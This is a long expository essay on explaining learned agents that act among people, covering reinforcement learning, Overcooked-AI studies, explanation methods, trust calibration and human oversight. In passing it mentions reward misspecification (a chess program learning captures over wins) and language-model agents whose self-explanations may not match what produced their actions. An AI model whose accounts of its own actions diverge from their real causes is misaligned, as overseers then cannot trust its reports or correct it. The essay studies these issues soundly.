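# Explaining Learned Agents That Act Among People: Methods, Trust and Oversight

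## Learned agents and the spaces they share with people

A learned agent is a system that observes its surroundings, repeatedly takes actions that change them, and acquires its behaviour through training. Learned agents drive cars, control robots, play video games alongside people, and work in browsers and code repositories. They often act in a shared environment, a physical or digital space where the actions of people and agents affect what the other can do next. A learned agent's behaviour usually depends on a neural network whose numerical weights nobody chose by hand. The people around it therefore can't consult a set of written rules to find out what it will do or why it acted as it did, so researchers have developed a range of methods for telling them.

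In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged robot for factories and warehouses. Earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers, but the company designed this one to work near people without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Lights or sounds warn bystanders that it is about to move, and when its sensors detect a person it may stop or sit down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner, and quotes Agility's technology chief, who explains that the response varies with the kind of human presence the system detects. A worker in the aisle may want to know whether the robot will get up once they step back, or whether it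 would have carried on had they stood a little further away, but they see only the kneeling and have to guess.

Only part of such a machine is learned. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a motion controller for an earlier Digit, a network of under one million adjustable numbers. In three or four days of computing, which covered decades of simulated time, it learned to keep the robot upright while the hands reach for given positions. Agility also surrounds the main control system with more conventional machinery. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes a separate safety computer that steps in if the main system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Explaining the kneeling therefore requires finding out which component triggered it, since the learned controller may only have carried out the movement.

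In the other case, a developer working on a laptop asks Codex CLI, OpenAI's software agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next. The program turns the request into a prompt and sends it to a large language model. The model returns either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the README. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One request can set off hundreds of these calls. The cycle ends when the model returns a message telling the user that the diagram has been added. By then the agent may have changed files on the laptop, and Bolin notes that such changes are often its main output. A developer who reads only the message has to assume that it describes the changes accurately.

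The worker has a second or two to react, while the developer can spend an afternoon rereading the files. Both want to predict the system they work with well enough to know when to rely on it and when to step in, and this need raises questions of trust and oversight.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Many learned agents, Digit's motion controller among them, come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to accumulate a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, give the standard description. Time runs in steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ, a representation of the current situation, and selects an action Aₜ. One step later the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁, always a single number, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The loop then repeats and yields a trajectory:

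S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

Everything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of its environment. Even a robot's own motors and joints are usually part of the environment rather than the agent. So is a worker in the aisle, whose movements are, for the agent, one more influence on the next state.

The formalism assumes that the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In practice, an agent often has only part of this information. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls this partial information an observation, to distinguish it from the full state. For example, a robot's cameras do not show who is standing behind the shelving.

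The policy, written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. Formally π(a|s) is the probability of selecting action a in state s. Training looks for a policy that earns the most reward over time, and to make "over time" precise Sutton and Barto define the return, the discounted sum of future rewards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the objective is the expected return, an average over all possible trajectories.

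From the return comes the Q-value, which many explanation methods rely on. It is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot illustrates this number. The robot earns 1 for each can and loses 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Suppose the battery is low, and another search has a 60 per cent chance of ending safely with two cans and a 40 per cent chance of ending in a rescue. The expected immediate reward of searching is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, and the immediate reward of going home to recharge is also 0. But recharging always leaves the robot with a full battery, which it can use to collect more cans later, while searching usually leaves it with a low one. Recharging therefore has the higher Q-value, which is why an onlooker might see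 the robot turn away from a can in plain view.

How does an agent come by such numbers? One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for each state and action and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The estimate moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A table of estimates becomes impractical with more than a modest number of states, so a neural network replaces it. Other algorithms adjust the policy network directly, so an agent need not contain Q-values.

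Knowing an agent's reward function is not enough to predict what the agent will do, because training may not produce the behavior it aimed for. Sutton and Barto describe the reward as the designer's way of telling the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. For this reason, they warn against rewarding subgoals. A chess program rewarded for captures, for example, might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

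### Agents built on language models

The same terms apply to Codex. The prompt is the observation, a command or a message is the action, and the language model is the policy. The training is different, though. Developers first pretrain the network on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then tune it with example dialogues, people's ratings of its answers and, increasingly, reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic test can supply the reward. Much of what shapes the policy therefore comes from text that people wrote for other purposes, and no single reward function describes the whole process.

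A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tools, which the surrounding program, or harness, lists in the prompt and runs when the model requests them. Codex offers a shell for running commands, a tool for keeping a plan, web search and any other tools the user connects. The shell accepts any command a person could type, so it allows a much wider range of actions than a robot arm, which may have only a handful of motors. The sandbox, which limits file and network access, covers only Codex's own shell; Bolin notes that connected tools have to enforce their own restrictions.

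The observation also grows, because every tool output lengthens the prompt. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call, so once a conversation exceeds a set token count, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. Later actions may then depend on a condensed form of the earlier session that the user cannot read. Language models also do not normally produce Q-values. They assign probabilities to tokens, which indicate how likely a command was but do not directly measure how much reward would follow it. Methods that start from Q-values need a substitute before they can be applied to these models.

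### Kinds of explanation

Explainable reinforcement learning grew out of work on classifiers, models that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces the surge of interest to a 2017 programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme began with classifiers and later widened to reinforcement learning. Researchers could reuse techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output, by treating the state as the input and the action as the label. But *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) argues that delayed rewards and long-term consequences call for new methods.

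Some policies are designed from the start so that a person can follow them, such as a small decision tree or a short list of rules. The literature calls this intrinsic interpretability. A post hoc explanation comes after training and concerns a policy that nobody built to be read. Surrogates, simpler models that imitate an agent so that people can examine them in its place, are post hoc but easy to mistake for intrinsically interpretable policies. A surrogate may be a perfectly legible decision tree, but the original network still chooses the actions, so the reader understands an approximation, as Milani and colleagues point out. People have to check its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what really produced the behaviour. Saulières groups directly learned readable policies and surrogates under interpretable policies, and counts 54 works on the former and 34 on the latter.

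Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. The worker who asks why the robot knelt just now wants a local explanation, which covers one decision. A site manager deciding whether the barriers can come down needs a global explanation, which covers the whole policy, including situations that have not come up yet. Saulières adds a target between the two, a particular sequence of interactions. Developers often want this kind of explanation, since a damaged file may result from twenty individually unremarkable commands.

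Explanation methods also differ in the access they need. Some require the inside of the model, such as its weights, the activity of its units or its Q-values. Others treat the agent as a black box and work from its behaviour alone. Policy graphs, which chart the situations an agent meets and the actions it takes in them, are one example. Developers can't always choose between the two kinds of method. The Codex harness is open source, but OpenAI's models run on the company's servers, and the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary beside an encrypted item. An outside developer can therefore study what the agent does and little else, whereas an engineer at OpenAI could look inside the model.

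### Overcooked-AI

Warehouses and code repositories are awkward places to compare explanation methods, and a good deal of research uses a small cooking game instead. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, to study how well trained agents cooperate with people. Two players share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They take onions from a dispenser and put three of them in a pot, where the soup cooks for 20 time steps. Someone then has to fetch a dish, fill it from the pot and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns a reward of 20 for both players, whoever did the work. At every step a player has six possible actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. (The current version,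 as PyPI's *Overcooked-AI* describes it, accepts soups of up to three ingredients.)

Agents receive a reward only when a soup is served, so the value of earlier steps depends heavily on the discount factor γ. If an agent drops the third onion into a pot and its partner serves the soup 25 steps later, the reward adds 20 × 0.99²⁴, or about 15.7, to the return from dropping the onion when γ = 0.99, but only about 1.6 when γ = 0.9. Such delayed rewards also slow learning. Carroll and colleagues therefore gave their agents extra reward during training for useful intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced it to zero.

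The kitchen's layout determines how much the players need each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player can make soup alone, but they do best by dividing the labour because one is better placed to load the pots and the other to deliver. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup without the other's help. Players can easily collide in Cramped Room, and in Coordination Ring they must move around a loop without blocking each other. In Counter Circuit, they do better to pass onions across a counter than to carry them the long way round.

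Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, and others with a model of human play learned from recorded games. For the second group, they treated the simulated human's choices as part of the environment's dynamics, just as the formalism treats a person's choices. Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three layouts and about the same as the best of the self-play agents in the other two.

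The self-play agents failed in ways that would baffle a human partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, they had learned to use only the top pot. When the human filled the bottom pot instead, the agent stood idle, waiting for the human to deliver a soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, they tended to expect movement in only one direction during any given part of the task, and kept colliding with people who came the other way until the person gave way. Some players worked out these habits during a game and adjusted to them, though they could only observe the agent's movements.

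## Why a learned agent's behaviour is hard to explain

When an agent in *Overcooked* stands idle beside the top pot, the player working with it can't tell from its movements alone whether it has crashed, is waiting for something, or has a plan whose benefit comes later. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar uncertainty while riding in his father's new car, which recognised traffic signs and adjusted its speed to match. At one point it slowed down far more than it needed to, and the two of them could not work out whether it had misread a sign, the cruise control had malfunctioned, or they had missed a sign that the car had recognised correctly. They spent the rest of the drive watching its response to each new sign, with his father ready to brake.

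### Sources of difficulty

Some actions make sense only because of an effect that comes much later. Huber gives the example of a warehouse robot crossing an empty stretch of floor, which looks pointless to anyone who doesn't know about the free shelf at the other end. Errors can also take a long time to become visible. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a perception error that distorts an agent's reasoning two steps later and its choice of tool two steps after that, but causes a visible failure only at the seventh step. If an agent that books flights misreads a date early on, every later search and payment may be a sensible response to the date it recorded, so an explanation of the payment alone would not reveal the mistake.

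The reward adds to the difficulty because it specifies a goal only indirectly. This can lead to failures like that of Sutton and Barto's chess program, but also to good strategies that surprise people. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength with strategies that were rare in human games. Before players analysed its games thoroughly, someone who saw one of its unusual moves could easily have taken it for a mistake. Huber notes that AlphaZero's strategies have since begun to influence how people play.

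In a shared environment, an agent's behaviour also depends partly on what others do. The driving scenes in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) include a car that turns early because an oncoming vehicle has stopped to give way, and another that joins a queue because a driver has left a gap. A full explanation of the early turn must include the oncoming driver as well as the turning car's policy. That driver may have stopped because the first car slowed down, in which case neither policy explains the encounter by itself. Similarly, when players in Overcooked-AI learned an agent's habits and changed their own play, the agent was then responding to people who were responding to it. When several language-model agents work together, one agent's misinterpretation of a message can cause errors in the others, and Zhu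 and colleagues argue that current methods do not expose such exchanges.

A learned agent can behave in ways nobody has tested when it encounters unfamiliar people or places. Describing how the idle *Overcooked* agent played with copies of itself would not have revealed how it would fail with a human partner. Any explanation drawn from past behaviour has this limit. For example, a year of records from one warehouse is a weak guide to what a robot will do when a school group visits another warehouse.

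Many people who need an explanation of an agent's behaviour lack the information to produce one. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) considers auditors who cannot see the model, the reward function or the design criteria unless the developer chooses to share them. Huber points out that many methods for explaining classifiers need a training dataset. A reinforcement-learning agent has no ready-made one, because it generates its experience by acting. Even with complete access, the behaviour would be hard to explain, because networks that take images as input typically have millions of interconnected parameters, and no single parameter represents a behaviour such as waiting until the soup is served.

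### Purposes and input features

Even someone with full access and a working explanation method may get a different kind of answer from the one they wanted.

*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) sets out a theory of how people explain what others do. People explain behaviour they consider intentional mainly by reasons, and behaviour they consider unintentional by causes. In the paper's example, Anne studies all night because she wants to do well in a test, and she is nervous about the result because she wants to do well. Her desire to do well is her reason for choosing to study, but it causes her nervousness without any choice on her part.

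A reason explanation assumes that the person was aware of the reason and that the action followed sensibly from it. That is, she wanted an outcome, believed that the action would bring it about, and so decided to act. Malle and colleagues also describe explanations that cite the background of a decision. For example, "Kim didn't vote because she is lazy" explains a deliberate choice without implying that Kim considered her laziness and decided on that basis.

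Explanations of learned agents fall into similar groups. A warehouse worker might give a reason, saying that the Digit robot knelt to avoid hitting anyone. Feature attribution, the family of methods that includes SHAP and LIME, might return a distance reading with a high score, which is much closer to the explanation of Anne's nerves. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced a decision, is the same type of explanation. Explaining the idle *Overcooked* agent by its practice with copies of itself gives the background, as with Kim.

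People seem to want reasons for what an agent does. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports de Graaf and Malle's argument that people who attribute human traits to machines will expect the sort of explanation they would expect for a person's behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues similarly observe that people tend not to look for a list of the conditions relevant to one action.

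Gyevnar and colleagues tested this preference. They showed 54 people short animations of traffic from above, drawn from 14 scenes, and asked them to write about the movements of one blue car. Four prompts for each scene asked what the car did, why it chose those actions to reach its goal, how the scene influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. A second group of 382 people then rated the 986 usable answers to the last three prompts. The best predictor of a high rating was how far an answer referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. Participants also mentioned purposes in 38 per cent of their answers to the first prompt, which asked only for a description. Half of the writers had been thinking of a self-driving car and half of "a car", but this had no detectable effect on the ratings.

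Explanations that cited causes also scored well, provided the causes were things a driver would notice. Answers about what had influenced the car scored about as high as answers about its purpose, and both scored higher than counterfactual answers about a changed scene. In one scene, the car turns right and stops at a crossing. An answer about obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, and one that cited the two pedestrians and the sharp turn scored 4.78. Another answer to the purpose prompt, "It just followed the directions", scored only 2.06. Nearly three-quarters of the rated answers combined at least two kinds of explanation.

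The study is weaker evidence against feature attribution than it may seem. People wrote all the explanations, so nobody rated the output of an explanation method, and a pedestrian at a crossing is much easier to understand as a cause than a ranking of pixels. The raters judged how satisfying and complete an explanation seemed, but did not have to predict the car's next move. The cars were animations with no trained policy behind them, so the explanations could not be checked for faithfulness. The low scores for counterfactuals may not generalise either. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier studies of simpler systems, such as a program that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit, in which people found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations.

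Huber contrasts trained agents with an older design, the belief-desire-intention framework, in which programmers define the goals explicitly. A trained network contains no such list of goals. A developer who wants to explain an action by its purpose therefore has to infer the purpose from the agent's behaviour or, with a language-model agent, use the explanation the agent generates, which may not match what produced the action.

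### Seeing intentions that are not there

Observers make such inferences easily. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, mostly people, and 19 told a connected story. In a common version, a man waits for a woman, who arrives with a rival. The remaining student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

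The experimenters also showed the film backwards to 44 other students. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One wrote about a man trapped by Fate, another about a prisoner who escapes his executioner, and a third about parents arguing over a child. These students had to answer questions about what kind of person each shape was, which invited human stories. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that people spontaneously see human actions in moving shapes. But the reversed film shows that a fluent story proves little, since viewers built very different ones from the same movements.

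People sometimes even attribute to robots beliefs about other people's minds. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 participants watched a video of a person moving a ball from under one cup to another while Pepper, a humanoid robot, was looking the other way. Nineteen per cent explained Pepper's behaviour by a belief that the person was deceiving it, although Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots have no working capacity for such beliefs. The participants who gave this explanation were less willing than the others to accept seemingly unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. A mistaken idea of what a robot believes may therefore affect how people deal with it.

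The habit is practical because, as Gyevnar and colleagues explain, a goal supports predictions even when circumstances change. A person who intends to drive home, for example, will take another route if the usual road is closed. But a learned agent may lack that flexibility. Anyone who concluded that the idle *Overcooked* agent wanted to serve soup would have wrongly expected it to collect one from the bottom pot. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that explaining an agent from outside, without access to its model or reward, becomes "an exercise in anthropomorphism" that risks self-deception. They propose still describing the agent in terms of intentions, but measuring how well each supposed intention fits its recorded behaviour.

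### Feature attribution over many steps

Feature attribution avoids guesses about intentions, but researchers developed it for single predictions, while an agent's failure may be spread over dozens of actions. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations.

One study used a static task, classifying job advertisements as IT or non-IT. The researchers ranked the words that influenced each prediction, made small changes to the input, and checked whether the ranking held. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.86 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted word scores, and 0.61 for a small neural network. Stability is a limited test, because a method can return the same wrong ranking every time.

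The agentic tasks came from two sets of problems. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini handled 50 customer-service requests, such as rebooking a flight. In AssistantBench, an agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks on the web. Both models date from 2025. Another model, GPT-5, then read the record of each run and flagged violations of six rules, without being told whether the run had succeeded. One rule, state tracking, requires the agent to keep a consistent picture of the task as it changes. An agent breaks this rule if it keeps using a booking detail that is no longer valid.

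The share of airline runs with each problem was as follows:

| Problem flagged | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions out of line with the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68% | 68% |
| Inconsistent state tracking | 53% | 19% |
| Invalid use of a tool | 32% | 45% |
| Poor choice of tool | 26% | 29% |
| Departure from the plan | 21% | 13% |

Inconsistent state tracking was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5 per cent of the runs with this problem and 73.5 per cent of those without it. Invalid tool use, however, was more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that agents can often recover from such errors, and that the errors may accompany more ambitious attempts.

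The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. With six rules and only 50 runs, chance could account for some of the gap. The finding is also a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, and a difficult request might both confuse the agent's record and make failure likely for other reasons. The pattern did not hold on AssistantBench, where inconsistent state tracking was slightly less common in failed runs, at 0.9 times the rate in successful ones. But only two of the AssistantBench runs succeeded, so that ratio means very little.

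The headline figure of 0.86 measures how steady an explanation is, while 2.7 measures the link between a type of error and failure, so comparing them cannot show that attribution works for classifiers and fails for agents. Chaduvula and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no labels, trained a logistic regression to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked alignment with the user's goal first, followed by state tracking and tool use. This ranking is a plausible summary of what mattered across the 50 runs, but it explains the logistic regression, not the agent. They never applied SHAP to the agent's own inputs, such as the text in its prompt when it chose a command. The experiment therefore didn't test their conclusion that attribution cannot reliably locate the fault in a particular run, though that conclusion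 may well be right. They did show that a judge with a step-by-step record can identify a specific broken rule in a specific run, which is not possible from six overall scores.

Zhu and colleagues make a more theoretical objection. SHAP scores a feature by the average change it makes when added to different combinations of the other features, and n features have 2ⁿ combinations. If the features are an agent's components, most combinations make no sense, because a planner, for example, cannot plan without observations. If a task succeeds only when perception and planning both work, SHAP gives each half the credit, as it would for any two indispensable parts. The objection is sound for whole components but weaker for attribution of a single decision. If someone had already traced a wrong booking to the step where the agent recorded the date, SHAP could still help to show which words in the prompt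 led to the error.

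## What trust and oversight require of an explanation

An explanation should be judged by the decisions it supports. For people who work beside a learned agent, the most common decision is how far to rely on it. Suppose a developer traces a wrong flight booking to the step at which the agent misread the date. This finding matters if it changes what people do, for example if they start checking dates by hand or stop the agent from making payments. If it only reassures them that somebody understands the problem, they may go on using the agent as before.

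### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Pilots and factory operators faced this decision long before learned agents arrived. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See review the research and define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. This attitude is distinct from the machine's trustworthiness, which depends on what the machine can do. Reliance is behaviour, and trust does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an autopilot and still steer by hand because there is no time to engage it.

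Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities. Overtrust leads to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Trust can match capability on average and still be of little use. A developer may correctly believe that a coding agent gets four in five changes right without knowing which ones to reject. Lee and See's term for what this trust lacks is "specificity". Trust has functional specificity if it is matched separately to each thing a system does, such as writing tests or altering a database. It has temporal specificity if it changes as the system's capability changes from one moment or situation to the next.

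Lee and See divide the information that can support trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it was built and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. People also infer one from another, for example by taking a good record as a sign of a sound method.

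Such inferences are less reliable with learned agents. For example, the self-play agents' performance with copies of themselves in Overcooked-AI was a poor guide to their performance with people. The designers' purpose also does not reveal what training produced, as the chess program rewarded for captures shows. Lewis, Li and Sycara (2020), in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork*, add that the purpose of a system that keeps learning may change during use, so its users need to hear about the change.

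An explanation can raise trust and make reliance worse. Suppose a coding agent proposes 100 changes, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty. Each sound change the developer accepts saves an hour, each faulty one costs five hours of repairs, and rejecting a change costs nothing. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose measuring miscalibration by the reward a team loses through following the wrong opinions:

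T = G − g

G is the total reward from making the best decision every time, and g is the reward the team obtained. In this example, G is 80 hours. The table compares three invented cases: no explanations, explanations that sound equally convincing for every change, and explanations that expose most of the faults.

| Explanations | Sound changes accepted | Faulty changes accepted | Hours saved (g) | Hours lost (T) |
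|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 4 | 50 | 30 |
| Equally convincing for all changes | 78 | 14 | 8 | 72 |
| Revealing most faults | 70 | 1 | 65 | 15 |

The convincing explanations raise the number of accepted changes from 74 to 92, and a questionnaire would probably record greater trust, but they remove most of the benefit of having the agent. With the revealing explanations, the developer accepts only 71 changes, fewer than with no explanation, and saves the most time. This ranking depends on how much time a faulty change wastes. If it wasted only half an hour, the convincing explanations would save slightly more than the other two conditions, 71 hours compared with 68 and 69.5.

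Henrique and Santos use reliance as a stand-in for trust because there is no definite measure of trust as an attitude. Their measure of trust therefore also includes losses with other causes, such as a developer being too busy to read the changes.

### What an overseer needs

The developer in this example can reject a change and has a reason to, but some people who supervise agents lack one or both. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main aim of oversight, and argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

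- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button may be enough for a factory robot, provided that it works.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. This includes knowing what the system is doing and what each possible intervention would lead to.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles may lose this if the job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders. Slamming a stop button by reflex still counts as self-controlled.
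- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard to other people's interests. A racist supervising a university's admissions software could have everything else on this list and use it to push down applicants of colour.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. It follows that a company can't make someone morally responsible for an agent just by naming them its overseer. A person who has no way to understand or stop the agent isn't morally responsible for failing to do so.

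An explanation directly provides only some of the conditions on this list. Sterz and colleagues consider sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight and judge which conditions each affects. They judge that training contributes to all four conditions, but that measures that make a system understandable, such as explanations and log files, contribute only to epistemic access. They reached these judgements by reasoning, and say that some need empirical research. Explanations may also hinder oversight. A long one can use up the seconds available to intervene, and a persuasive one could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for information. Sterz and colleagues treat this bias as a threat to self-control and intentions as well as to knowledge. Designers have even less control over overseers' motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight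 of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Even epistemic access doesn't always require an explanation. A person who sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague knows enough to press the stop button. They need more information when they can't tell from the scene what will happen next or what an intervention would do. For example, cutting the power to a two-legged robot might make it fall on the person it was about to avoid.

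### Situation awareness and transparency

Designers of control rooms and cockpits have a more detailed account of what people need to know, called situation awareness. Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, builds on this theory to set out what an agent's interface should show. The last column of the table below applies the report's model to the kneeling warehouse robot, with invented messages.

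| Level | What the person does (Endsley) | What the interface shows (Chen and colleagues) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Person detected, kneeling |
| 2 | Comprehends | Its reasoning and the constraints on its plans | Must stay down while anyone is within reach |
| 3 | Projects | Predicted outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | Will probably stand up five seconds after the aisle clears |

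Endsley's levels build on each other, but an interface need not always show all of Chen and colleagues' levels. When time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The warehouse worker is in this position, and can leave examining the agent's reasoning to whoever investigates afterwards. Extra information also adds to the operator's workload, although an interface can offset some of this by calculating projections for the operator.

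The model draws partly on the belief-desire-intention framework, so it suits agents whose goals an interface can display directly. A trained network's goals would have to be inferred, so even a Level 1 display of them could be wrong. Projections raise a similar problem because they have to come from a simulation, a record of past behaviour or a separate predictive model.

Chen and colleagues say they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who learns from an interface that an agent is unreliable should trust the agent less. They want operators to accept the agent's accurate suggestions and override its inaccurate ones. They also recognize that an operator may rightly override a bad suggestion but then make a different mistake. An explanation that only exposes the fault would not help this operator, who also needs to know what would work. *Situation Awareness-Based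 Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that operators in later simulations performed better with more transparent agents and rated those agents more trustworthy.

### Demands on the explanation

An explanation that serves these purposes must be faithful to what produced the behaviour and understandable to the person receiving it. It must also be relevant to their decision, short enough to take in, and available in time.

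Making an explanation more faithful tends to make it harder to understand. A complete account of the motion controller in the earlier Digit robot would list all its weights and the arithmetic that combines them. That account would be faithful, but no worker could use it. An account that workers could use must leave out nearly everything, and it can mislead them if the details it keeps are poorly chosen.

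Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that any explanation simpler than the original model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust it. The problem is worse for agents because they act repeatedly. If a surrogate had an independent 90 per cent chance of matching each action, it would match all 20 actions in a run only about 12 per cent of the time.

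The argument works best against surrogate models. But an explanation of a single decision can be incomplete without being false. "The robot knelt because it detected a person" might be true, even though it omits almost everything about the robot. Somebody would still have to check that the detection, and not a fault, triggered the movement.

Close agreement between a surrogate and a model doesn't establish that the surrogate is faithful. Rudin considers models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most use age and criminal history but not race, which is correlated with both in the data Rudin has examined. An explanation that cited race could therefore reproduce many of the predictions even though the model never used race. Similarly, a surrogate might copy a robot's movements by tracking shadows on the floor when the robot itself responds to distance readings. The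 surrogate would stop matching the robot when the lighting changed.

An explanation can also be easy to read yet tell people very little. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same picture of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they cannot show how the network chose between the two labels.

Whether an explanation is relevant depends on who is asking. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), observe that an explanation written for a system's manufacturer may mean almost nothing to a doctor. They also separate explanation, an account of why a system reached a judgement, from justification, an account of why the judgement is a good one. A developer may need both. If a coding agent deleted a file because its name resembled that of a temporary file, that reason explains the deletion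 but does not establish whether the project still needed the file.

*Towards algorithm auditing* recommends that explanations arrive promptly and suit the recipient's expertise, and notes that US credit agencies generally give people at most four reasons for a score. Four reasons would be too many for someone standing in front of a robot, for whom the best explanation available may be a warning light that comes on before the robot moves. An investigator with hours to study the same event can use a much fuller account.

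### Measuring whether an explanation works

Researchers often check such qualities by asking people to rate their satisfaction with an explanation or their own understanding. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these ratings are opinions, which may change with the wording of a question or the choice of participants. They recommend also measuring what people can do with an explanation, and illustrate several tests with a small grid game in which a trained agent controls a soldier protecting a villager from skeletons.

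In the simplest test, participants predict the agent's next action, π(s), from a state s and an explanation of the policy π. In the example, the correct answer is that the soldier moves north, towards the skeleton threatening the villager. Researchers can run this test in almost any environment, but participants may guess correctly without the explanation. Anyone who sees an *Overcooked* player carrying a full dish towards the serving counter, for example, will probably guess the next move. The experiment therefore needs a comparison group that receives no explanation. Researchers also cannot use the test for explanations that reveal the next action, even though these may be just what a worker in the aisle needs.

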